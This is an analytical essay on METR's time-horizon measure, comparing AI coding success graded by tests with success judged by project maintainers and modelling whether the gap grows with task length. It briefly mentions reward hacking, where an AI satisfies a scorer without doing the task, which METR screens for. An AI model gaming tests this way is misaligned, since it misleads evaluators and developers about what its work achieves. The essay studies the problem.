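# Whether the gap between benchmark and real-world coding success grows with task length

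## How coding benchmarks are graded and how task length is measured

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for deciding which solutions are correct. AI developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. Grading is usually automatic, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Software teams apply a stricter rule to their own work, because someone responsible for the code also reads each change and decides whether to accept it. This difference matters for forecasting because the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of AI progress in software, relies on automatic grading. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

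### From bug report to merge

Work on shared software often starts with an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. For example, an issue about METR's own analysis code included the error message from a crash in a step that draws a chart: no file or directory existed at the path where the chart should have gone. A developer who takes up an issue edits a copy of the repository (the project's code and its history) and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared version. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, reads the proposal, may ask for revisions, and merges it if satisfied.

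If a patch stops the crash, a test can confirm this by running the step and checking that a chart appears. The maintainer has more to check. The patch might work by suppressing the error, so that later failures of a different kind go unreported. It might duplicate the project's existing function for creating output folders, leave the documentation describing the old behavior, or be so tangled that the next person to open the file can't tell what it is for. A test suite can miss all of these faults, and much of the extra work they cause falls on whoever edits the code next.

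In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's method, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) took this issue and four others from the same repository and had maintainers score the solutions as if reviewing pull requests. A solution earned 1 if the maintainer could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was wrong and needed a fundamental rework. On the chart bug, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 over six attempts and its older GPT-4o averaged 0.35 over five. Both models are now long out of date and the sample is tiny, but the scale is still instructive because a patch that needs only minor changes scores much closer to failure than to success.

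### Grading by tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from public issues and their merged fixes. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Carlos Jimenez and colleagues describe collecting about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. A change to the test files suggests that the developer added a test for the fix. They then discarded any task without at least one "fail-to-pass" test, which fails on the code before the human fix and passes after it. The resulting benchmark has 2,294 tasks, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025).

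The AI receives the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the human patch or its tests, and returns its own patch. Under the usual criterion, given in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the submission succeeds if the patch applies to the code and the associated tests pass, especially the fail-to-pass tests from the original developer's fix. The AI's patch does not have to resemble the human one.

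Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible because the issue was too vague or the tests were misleading. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted, with three annotators per task. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes this vetting as removing underspecified issues and overly restrictive tests. This helps with tests that fail good patches, but it probably does much less about tests that pass bad patches and so inflate the success rate.

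Developers wrote the benchmark's tests to accompany patches that a maintainer would read anyway, so the tests never had to catch every error. The benchmark grades solutions with the same tests, but without a maintainer reading the code.

Evaluators rely on automated tests mainly because human review would take too long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements and methods, describes six independent runs on each task, or roughly 1,000 runs for each model. If a maintainer spent half an hour on each run, one model would take 500 hours of review by people who know the code. Tests also give the same result on the same patch every time, which makes it easier to compare models released years apart. METR does have people review runs flagged for possible reward hacking, where an AI satisfies the scorer without doing the task. But an honest solution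 that passes the tests still counts as a success, even if a maintainer would have sent it back.

### Putting tasks on a scale of human time

A pass rate depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, so 60% on easy tasks may reflect less ability than 20% on hard ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore rated each task by its human time, *t*, which is how long the task takes a skilled person. This scale can include both a three-second multiple-choice question and an eight-hour engineering project.

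METR's first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. SWAA supplied 66 single-step actions that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which file is most likely to contain a password. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each given a fixed rating of eight hours. METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals with about five years' experience.

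The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the durations of successful attempts. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, that gives two hours, while the ordinary average would give two and a half, so a single slow attempt counts for less. Kwa and colleagues note that leaving out failed attempts biases the time ratings downward, most of all on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded.

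The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. A maintainer fixed the chart bug in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81 minutes to fix it. Across the issues METR tried, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no background in the project. SWE-bench Verified instead uses annotators' estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, so an hour on its scale is not the same amount of work as an hour on METR's.

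A job that takes a long time isn't always a long task in METR's sense. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what came before. In such work, an early mistake can affect everything built on it.

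The length ratings are weakest for the longest tasks. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them rated at eight hours or more, but had human timings for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement.

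### From runs to a horizon

Once it has human times for the tasks, METR runs an AI on each task several times and records each run as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR converts the score to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. AIs tend to fail more often on longer tasks. METR then draws a smooth curve through the results, with human time on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that going from one hour to two covers the same distance as going from ten to twenty.

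The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. Write S(t) for test-graded success, the probability that the AI's solution to a task of length *t* passes the tests. Then

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and β that best match the observed successes and failures. The value *h* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, because when t equals *h*, the fraction t/h is 1 and S(t) is one half for any β. METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon, but "test horizon" is more exact here because success means passing automatic scoring.

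The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, meaning the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, equal (h/t)^β. With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds. A smaller β gives a gentler slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8 to 1. (Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2, so their β is about 0.69 times as large for the same curve.)

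For example, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite. A 40-hour task is 2,400 minutes, or 7.5 times that horizon, so with β = 1 the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 7.5), or about 12%. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths and for a gentler slope.

| Human time | S(t) with β = 1 | S(t) with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 94% |
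| 80 minutes | 80% | 75% |
| 320 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 12% | 17% |

These success rates are averages over tasks of a given length, and individual tasks vary a great deal. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long the AI itself works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

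The logistic curve is convenient but fits imperfectly. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve, they found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. They estimate that extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that horizons have grown by a roughly constant percentage in each period. The usual measure of such growth is its doubling time. A two-hour horizon reaches 16 hours after three doublings, which takes 21 months if the doubling time is seven months and 12 months if it is four.

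Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for the period from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Later measurements point to faster growth. On its enlarged suite, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a task length of about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. It cites The Information's coverage of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

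Errors in the human timings affect estimated growth rates less than they affect the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in those timings through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, but the growth rate stays the same.

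Grading errors may or may not cancel out in the same way. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of an algorithm scoring it, and it has since had maintainers review patches that passed their tests. Measuring that drop at a single task length doesn't show how it affects the trend, because models keep moving on to longer tasks. The effect depends on whether tests overstate success by the same proportion on a ten-minute fix and on a week-long project.

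## Stating the two models so that they make different predictions

Test-graded success, S(t), leaves out the reviewer's decision. Write q(t) for acceptance among passing solutions, meaning the share of test-passing solutions of length *t* that a competent reviewer would accept as they stand. Accepted success, R(t), is the chance that a solution gets through both the tests and the review:

R(t) = S(t) × q(t)

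Accepted success, R(t), is the share of solutions that pass multiplied by q(t), the share of passing solutions that reviewers accept. If 60% of solutions to two-hour tasks pass and reviewers accept 70% of those, accepted success is 42%. The equation is true by definition, so the two models differ only in how q(t) changes with task length. The review horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which R(t) falls to 50%.

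q(t) partly reflects how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. When METR showed maintainers human-written patches that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. Dividing an AI's acceptance rate by this human baseline corrects for this, so a raw rate of 40% becomes 59%. The correction can determine whether an AI has a review horizon at all, because an AI whose acceptance rate never exceeds 50% has none.

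### A fixed discount

The constant-factor model sets q(t) equal to the same number *c* at every task length. To find the review horizon, set accepted success to one half and solve for *t*:

c / (1 + (t/h)^β) = 1/2

(t/h)^β = 2c − 1

t = h(2c − 1)^(1/β)

If reviewers accept 75% of passing solutions and β = 1, the review horizon is half the test horizon, whether the test horizon is ten minutes or a month. If they accept half or fewer, no positive *t* solves the equation, because accepted success stays below 50% even on very short tasks, where nearly every solution passes the tests.

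This also follows without the logistic curve. Under a fixed discount, R(t) equals one half where S(t) = 1/(2c), so the review horizon is a test horizon at a stricter pass rate. With c = 0.625, that rate is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, three days less than the doubling time for the 50% horizon. So if reviewers had rejected 37.5% of passing work from every AI in the period they studied, review horizons would have been four to six times shorter than test horizons but would have grown at almost the same pace.

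The gap between the horizons can be large even when the discount is moderate. With β = 1 and c = 0.57, 2c − 1 is 0.14, so the review horizon is about one seventh of the test horizon. METR found a gap of about this size on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was roughly 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by maintainers' decisions. A reviewer who rejects 43% of passing solutions at every task length would produce a sevenfold gap, so a gap of that size is not by itself evidence that AI code gets worse as tasks get longer. The ratio of the test horizon to the review horizon is also very sensitive to *c* near one half, rising from 2 at c = 0.75 to 5 at c = 0.6 and 25 at c = 0.52.

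A flat stretch in the success curve, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, widens the gap further. Where success barely changes with length, a small drop in success moves the 50% point a long way. METR's two estimates for GPT-5 were 39 minutes and 2 minutes, a twentyfold difference that spans almost exactly this range. (SWE-bench Verified rates human time differently from METR's own suite, so its flat stretch may lie elsewhere.)

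The review horizon stays a fixed fraction of the test horizon only if β is the same for every AI, and estimates of β vary. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the curve separately to each AI on METR's enlarged suite. The estimated exponent 1/β was 0.99 for Gemini 3 Pro, with a test horizon of 218 minutes, and 1.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a test horizon of 664 minutes. Suppose reviewers accept exactly 75% of passing work from both. The formula then gives review horizons of about 110 and 212 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's test horizon is about three times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, but its review horizon is less than twice as long. Judged by horizons alone, the gap would appear to widen even though the discount is the same for both AIs.

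Other evidence suggests that the true slopes differ less than these fitted ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that a curve with one β for all AIs predicted held-out runs better than curves with separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, which agrees with an earlier check in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The near-equal doubling times at 50% and 80% also suggest that β was fairly stable up to early 2025. A shared slope is a reasonable default, but comparing acceptance rates directly is safer than inferring them from the ratio of two horizons.

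### Defects that build up

In the accumulation model, hidden defects serious enough to cause a rejection arise at a rate of λ per human-hour of work, and a reviewer rejects any solution that contains at least one. Because λ is measured in human time, it doesn't depend on how fast the AI writes code.

Divide a task of length *t* into *n* short stretches, each with a chance λt/n of introducing a defect. If the stretches are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter this approaches

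q(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied it to the chance of passing METR's tasks. Here S(t) stays logistic, and the exponential describes only what happens to solutions after they pass.

The defect half-life is the task length, in hours of human work, at which reviewers accept 50% of passing solutions. It equals 0.693/λ. A half-life of four hours means λ = 0.173, or an average of one serious hidden defect for every 5.8 hours of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the acceptance rate, so with this half-life reviewers accept 84% of passing solutions at one hour, 71% at two, 50% at four and 25% at eight.

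The review horizon is now the value of *t* that solves

1 + (t/h)^β = 2e^(−λt)

This equation has no simple formula for its solution, but it can be solved by trial and error. For a test horizon of eight hours, β = 1 and a four-hour half-life, setting t = 2.5 makes the left side 1.31 and the right side 1.30, so the answer is just under two and a half hours. The table compares this model with a fixed discount of c = 0.75, again with β = 1.

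| Test horizon | Review horizon, c = 0.75 | Gap | Review horizon, defect half-life of 4 hours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 2× | 0.75 hours | 1.3× |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 2× | 2.5 hours | 3.3× |
| 40 hours | 20 hours | 2× | 3.5 hours | 11× |

Under accumulation, the review horizon can never reach four hours, because at that length reviewers reject half of all passing solutions. Even an AI that passed every test would only just reach 50%. From the first row to the last, the test horizon doubles more than five times, while the review horizon doubles about twice. The last row roughly matches the working-week horizon that Faisal reports for late 2026.

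For the AI with a one-hour horizon, the fixed discount is the more pessimistic model. The two acceptance curves cross at about an hour and 40 minutes, where both models predict 75% acceptance. A review study that used only tasks taking a person one to two hours would find roughly the same acceptance rate under either model, however many solutions it included. The models differ most on tasks of a few minutes and on tasks of a day or more, but METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it was then using.

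### Growth with length and growth across generations

Reviewers may accept a smaller share of a single AI's passing solutions as tasks get longer. Separately, the ratio between the test horizon and the review horizon may grow from one generation of AI to the next. Either can happen without the other, but people often confuse them because they give the long tasks to the newer systems.

Suppose that defects do build up, but that each generation introduces them more slowly, and that λ falls exactly as fast as *h* rises. Then λ = k/h for some constant *k*, and

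R(t) = e^(−k(t/h)) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Task length now appears only as a fraction of the test horizon, so R(t) crosses 50% at the same fraction of *h* for every AI, and the two horizons double at the same pace. For example, if the defect half-life is always half the test horizon and β = 1, test horizons of 1, 8 and 40 hours give review horizons of about 0.3, 2.5 and 12 hours, a 3.3-fold gap each time. Yet for each of these AIs, acceptance falls from 84% on tasks an eighth as long as its test horizon to 25% on tasks as long as the horizon. Ord makes a similar point about test success: if the failure rate halved every seven months, the horizon at every level of reliability would double every seven months.

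In the opposite case, the test horizon can grow faster than the review horizon even though defects do not build up in either system. Suppose reviewers accept 75% of passing work from an AI with an eight-hour test horizon and 60% from its successor with a 40-hour test horizon, regardless of task length. The review horizons are then four and eight hours, so the test horizon has grown fivefold and the review horizon twofold.

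So neither equal doubling times nor a gap that widens over the years can settle whether defects accumulate. Testing that requires comparing the same AI's results on tasks of different lengths. Testing whether the trend in test horizons overstates progress requires comparing successive AIs, and there the trend in λ matters as much as its present value. With β = 1, the accumulation model always puts the review horizon between 46% and 100% of the shorter of the test horizon and the defect half-life. If the test horizon doubles every four months and the half-life every eight, the review horizon will eventually double about every eight months.

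### Mixed cases

Neither pure model is likely to be exactly right, and some of the mixtures are hard to recognize. The simplest is a fixed discount with slow accumulation on top:

q(t) = c × e^(−λt)

With c = 0.75 and a defect half-life of 40 hours, test horizons of 1, 8 and 40 hours give review horizons of about 0.5, 3.3 and 10 hours. The first two are close to the constant-factor result, and the third is half of it. The build-up of defects would barely show on short tasks, because acceptance falls only from 75% at ten minutes to 72% at two hours. A study would need about 5,600 reviewed solutions at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, and METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI pull requests in total.

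Another complication is that some defects don't stay hidden. A badly designed data structure may get in the way two hours later, when the AI tries to add a feature that depends on it. If the AI can't recover, the run fails its tests, and the damage shows up in S(t) instead of q(t). If it notices and repairs the fault, the defect disappears. In either case, the solutions that pass contain only the defects that haven't yet caused trouble. If a defect takes an average of *D* hours of further work to surface, with the same chance of surfacing in each hour, acceptance becomes

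q(t) = e^(−λD(1 − e^(−t/D)))

With a four-hour defect half-life and D = 2, acceptance is 87% at one hour and 74% at four, then stays at about 71% from eight hours onward. On long tasks this looks like a fixed discount, even though defects keep arriving at the same rate. A flat q(t) therefore shows only that defects don't build up unseen, which is what matters for the gap. The AI's code may still be deteriorating in ways that already shorten its test horizon.

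Differences between tasks also change the shape of the curve. Ord observes in a footnote that averaging exponential curves with different rates produces one that falls more slowly at long lengths than any single exponential. Suppose half of all tasks never produce hidden defects, and the other half have a defect half-life of two hours. Average acceptance is then 85% at one hour and 62% at four, and it levels off at 50% instead of falling to zero. The four-hour ceiling also disappears, so an AI with a 40-hour test horizon has a review horizon of 5.7 hours. This mixture is more believable than the pure exponential, under which reviewers would accept about one in a thousand passing solutions to 40-hour tasks.

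The same problem makes a falling curve hard to interpret. Zhao proves that, depending on how tasks differ, a logistic success curve with β of 1 or less could come from tasks whose failure rates stay constant or rise as the work proceeds. If β is below 1, the failure rates could also be falling. Similarly, if long tasks tend to come from projects with stricter standards, the acceptance rate q(t) will fall with length even if AI errors never compound. The only way to resolve these ambiguities is to observe the same task at several lengths.

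Finally, the gap might shrink as tasks get longer. Long benchmark tasks may have more thorough tests, or an AI may pick up a project's conventions as it works. The constant-factor formula still holds at the review horizon if *c* is the acceptance rate for tasks of that length. If acceptance is 60% on 12-minute tasks and 80% on 24-hour tasks, and β = 1, an AI with a one-hour test horizon has a review horizon of 12 minutes, and one with a 40-hour test horizon has a review horizon of 24 hours. From the first AI to the second, the test horizon grows 40-fold and the review horizon 120-fold, so the tests would understate progress.

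Whether the gap shrinks can also depend on the unit. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff estimated that AI pull requests that had passed their tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average before a maintainer could merge them. The tasks in that study had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, so the repairs took about a third as long as the original work. METR describes these estimates as very rough. But if repairs took 26 minutes at every task length, they would add only about 5% to an eight-hour task. Reviewers could still reject the same share of solutions at every length, as in the constant-factor model, while the repair time shrank relative to the length of the task.

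### Reasons to expect each model

The best argument for a fixed discount is that many reasons for rejecting a pull request apply whatever its size. A project may require documentation, consistent formatting and new tests for every change. An AI that neglects these will probably neglect them on a ten-line fix as well as on a large feature.

METR's *Research Update* offers a little support for this. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and METR staff reviewed one solution to each of 15 of them. None was ready to merge. The reviewers found formatting, linting or typing problems in 75% of the runs that passed the original developer's tests and 73% of those that failed. Documentation was missing or substandard in 75% of passing runs and 89% of failing ones, and tests were inadequate in 100% and 91%. Since these faults were about as common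 in passing runs as in failing ones, the agent seems to make them regardless of a task's difficulty, rather than making more of them as tasks get harder. But only four of the reviewed runs had passed, and the study compared passing runs with failing ones rather than short tasks with long ones.

Trends across AI generations also provide some evidence for a constant factor. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 aspects of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. AIs did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks. METR's reviewers likewise saw AIs make decent, if incomplete, progress on softer goals such as documentation, and thought AIs might be improving at these about as fast as at core functionality. These findings make it more plausible that the two horizons grow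 together, but they don't show that q(t) is flat for any one AI.

Accumulation is plausible because a reviewer has to be satisfied with the whole change. Each further hour of work brings another chance to introduce something unacceptable, and a single serious fault is enough for a rejection. The AI can correct its code when a test fails, but it gets no error message for a hidden defect such as a duplicated function, so the defect remains and later code may come to depend on it. METR suggests that documentation and code quality become more useful as projects grow in scope and complexity, which would make neglecting them more harmful on long tasks. This argument is weakest in assuming that the AI doesn't go back and clean up. A good developer rereads earlier work partway through a week-long project, and an AI might too.

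Training methods give a separate reason to expect the gap to widen, but only across generations of AIs. AI developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in which a system practices on tasks that a program can score. METR's *Research Update* points out that this should improve performance on automatically checkable work more than on other work. In a 2025 comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, someone who worked in METR's codebase reported that AIs were improving faster on well-defined tasks than in daily work on that codebase. The commenter expected this trend to break once AI companies got better at applying reinforcement learning to realistic tasks. METR similarly cautions that AI judges might learn to supply a useful reward for quality. The training effect would lower *c* from one generation to the next without necessarily making any single AI worse on longer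 tasks.

A mixture of the two models seems more likely than either alone, because some faults occur regardless of a pull request's size and others become more likely as the amount of code grows. In practice, the effect of the second kind depends on how the defect half-life compares with the test horizon. With no fixed discount and β = 1, a half-life of 400 hours would reduce a 40-hour test horizon to a 35-hour review horizon, while a half-life of 4 hours would reduce it to 3.5 hours.

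### What each model predicts

The table covers both models, plus a version of each in which the discount or the defect rate changes between generations. It assumes that all AIs share the same β and that the human baseline is the same at every length. If reviewers also reject more human work on long tasks, q(t) will fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Measurement | Fixed discount, same *c* for all AIs | Fixed discount, *c* falls with each generation | Accumulation, same λ for all AIs | Accumulation, λ falls as fast as *h* rises |
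|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance on tasks of a few minutes | *c* | *c*, lower for newer AIs | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Acceptance when the same AI gets tasks twice as long | Unchanged | Unchanged | Squared, e.g. from 84% to 71% | Squared |
| Acceptance of a newer AI's work at the same length | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
| Acceptance at each AI's own test horizon | Unchanged | Falls with each generation | Falls with each generation | Unchanged |
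| Test horizon divided by review horizon, over generations | Steady | Grows | Grows | Steady |
| Limit on the review horizon | None if *c* is above 0.5 | Disappears when *c* reaches 0.5 | The defect half-life | Rises in step with *h* |

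## Measuring the gap with maintainer review

Measuring how often passing solutions would be accepted requires reviewers who know the project to judge AI patches that passed their tests. METR (2026) did this in March with patches for SWE-bench Verified and maintainers of some of its projects. The study gives strong evidence that tests overstated success for models released in 2024 and 2025, but very little evidence on whether the overstatement grows with task length, mainly because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

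### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Models passed the tests about as often on those 95 issues as on the full set, so the sample doesn't look unusually easy or hard.

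The AI patches came from runs that Epoch AI, a research group, had already made with five models. METR's maintainers reviewed the ones that passed their tests: 30 from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those 265 patches and 31 that had failed make up the study's 296 AI patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

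METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. A maintainer read the patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. Maintainers who requested changes said whether the main reason was that the patch didn't fix the problem, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable and estimated how long they would have needed to write the fix themselves.

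METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch. This blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a fix that the project had already merged or recognize habits typical of AI code. Each issue also came up several times, since several models had solved it, so METR spread these attempts over successive waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave. It then checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient over time. Acceptance changed by only 1.6 percentage points from one wave to the next, with a standard error of 3.7.

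The reviews differed from normal ones in two ways. The projects' automatic checks couldn't run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly prompted the AIs to write any. This made the review more lenient than a real one.

### Strict reviewers and strict tests

The human baseline of 68% partly reflects maintainers' individual tastes. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

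Dividing merge rates by this baseline is reasonable, but the baseline comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The correction also assumes that reviewers are equally strict at every task length, and 47 patches are too few to confirm that. It also doesn't account for the fact that human developers can usually revise a patch after feedback, whereas each AI had a single attempt.

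METR also counted every patch that failed its tests as rejected, which would exaggerate the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions if some of those patches were good. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers write them to validate one particular change. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed in some way.

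As a check, the maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on one of those issues (3.7%). If that rate holds for all failing patches, counting the valid ones as passes would narrow the gap by only about two points. But the sample wasn't random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would remove about half of the gap. The estimates of flawed tasks make a rate near the low end more likely.

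### The size of the gap

After the baseline correction, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-graded pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable. Under this standard, the corrected scores were still about half the test-graded pass rate.

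The corrected and uncorrected gaps together imply that about 58% of AI attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. Average acceptance among passing solutions, *q*, was therefore about 39% before the correction and 58% after it. Given the uncertainty in the human baseline, the corrected figure ranges from roughly 49% to 73%. The constant-factor model is very sensitive to this range. With β = 1, a discount of 0.73 gives a test horizon about twice the review horizon, while a discount of 0.49 leaves no review horizon at all.

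The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

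Hidden defects include real bugs as well as violations of project style. Better tests could catch some of the bugs, while METR thinks better prompting could probably resolve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. The study's 58% is for these models with one attempt and a generic set-up, and METR explicitly doesn't treat it as a limit on what they could do.

### Whether the gap grew between models

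METR fitted straight lines to the pass rates and merge rates by model release date. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate (standard error 5.5). The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and it varies widely with the choice of data. In the table, a positive trend difference means that pass rates rose faster than merge rates, and standard errors are in parentheses.

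| Data | Average gap (points) | Difference in trend (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, corrected | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, corrected | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, corrected | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, corrected | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

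The average gap is clearly positive in every row, but the trend is much less stable. Excluding GPT-5, the only model in the sample that did not lead the field on release, cuts the difference in trend by more than half and doubles its standard error. On scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, it isn't evidence against a fixed discount. If reviewers always accept 58% of passing work, each extra point on the tests adds only 0.58 points to the merge rate, so the gap in points widens as models improve. The counts of passing patches imply that the pass rate rose from about 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or roughly 28 points a year. With a fixed discount of 0.58, the merge rate would rise about 12 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. In the uncorrected data, where acceptance is 39%, the predicted difference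 is about 17 points a year. METR's estimates of 9.6 and 15.5 are both slightly smaller than these predictions, and well within one standard error of them.

### Turning merge decisions into horizons

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, using the logistic method of Kwa and colleagues and the time estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified. The ratios in the last column are calculated from METR's rounded figures.

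| Model | Test horizon | Review horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6.3 |

The ratio rises through the first four models and then falls to 6.3 for the model with the longest test horizon, so the gap does not grow consistently with the test horizon. Rounding also makes the ratios imprecise when review horizons are this short. A review horizon reported as 2 minutes could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, which alone puts GPT-5's ratio between about 15 and 26.

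The middle value is 6.3, almost exactly what the constant-factor formula predicts for 58% acceptance and β = 1. This may be a coincidence, because METR describes fitting the review curve to merge decisions and doesn't mention correcting them for the human baseline. If it used uncorrected decisions, a model would appear to have a gap of 2.8 times even if maintainers accepted its passing patches at the same 68% rate as merged human work.

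Uncorrected decisions also cause a more basic problem. With acceptance fixed at 39%, it never reaches one half, so there is no true review horizon. A fitted logistic curve will produce one anyway, because the formula makes the curve approach 100% as tasks get shorter.

An AI with a 50-minute test horizon, β = 1 and a fixed acceptance rate of 39% would have an accepted success rate of 33% on 10-minute tasks, 24% on half-hour tasks and 11% on two-hour tasks. A logistic curve fitted to those three points crosses 50% at just under three minutes, about one seventeenth of the test horizon. Real review horizons of a few minutes could arise the same way. METR cautions that its estimates require extrapolation, because the benchmark's tasks span a narrow range of lengths. The annotators' times are also broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR replaced each band with its geometric mean.

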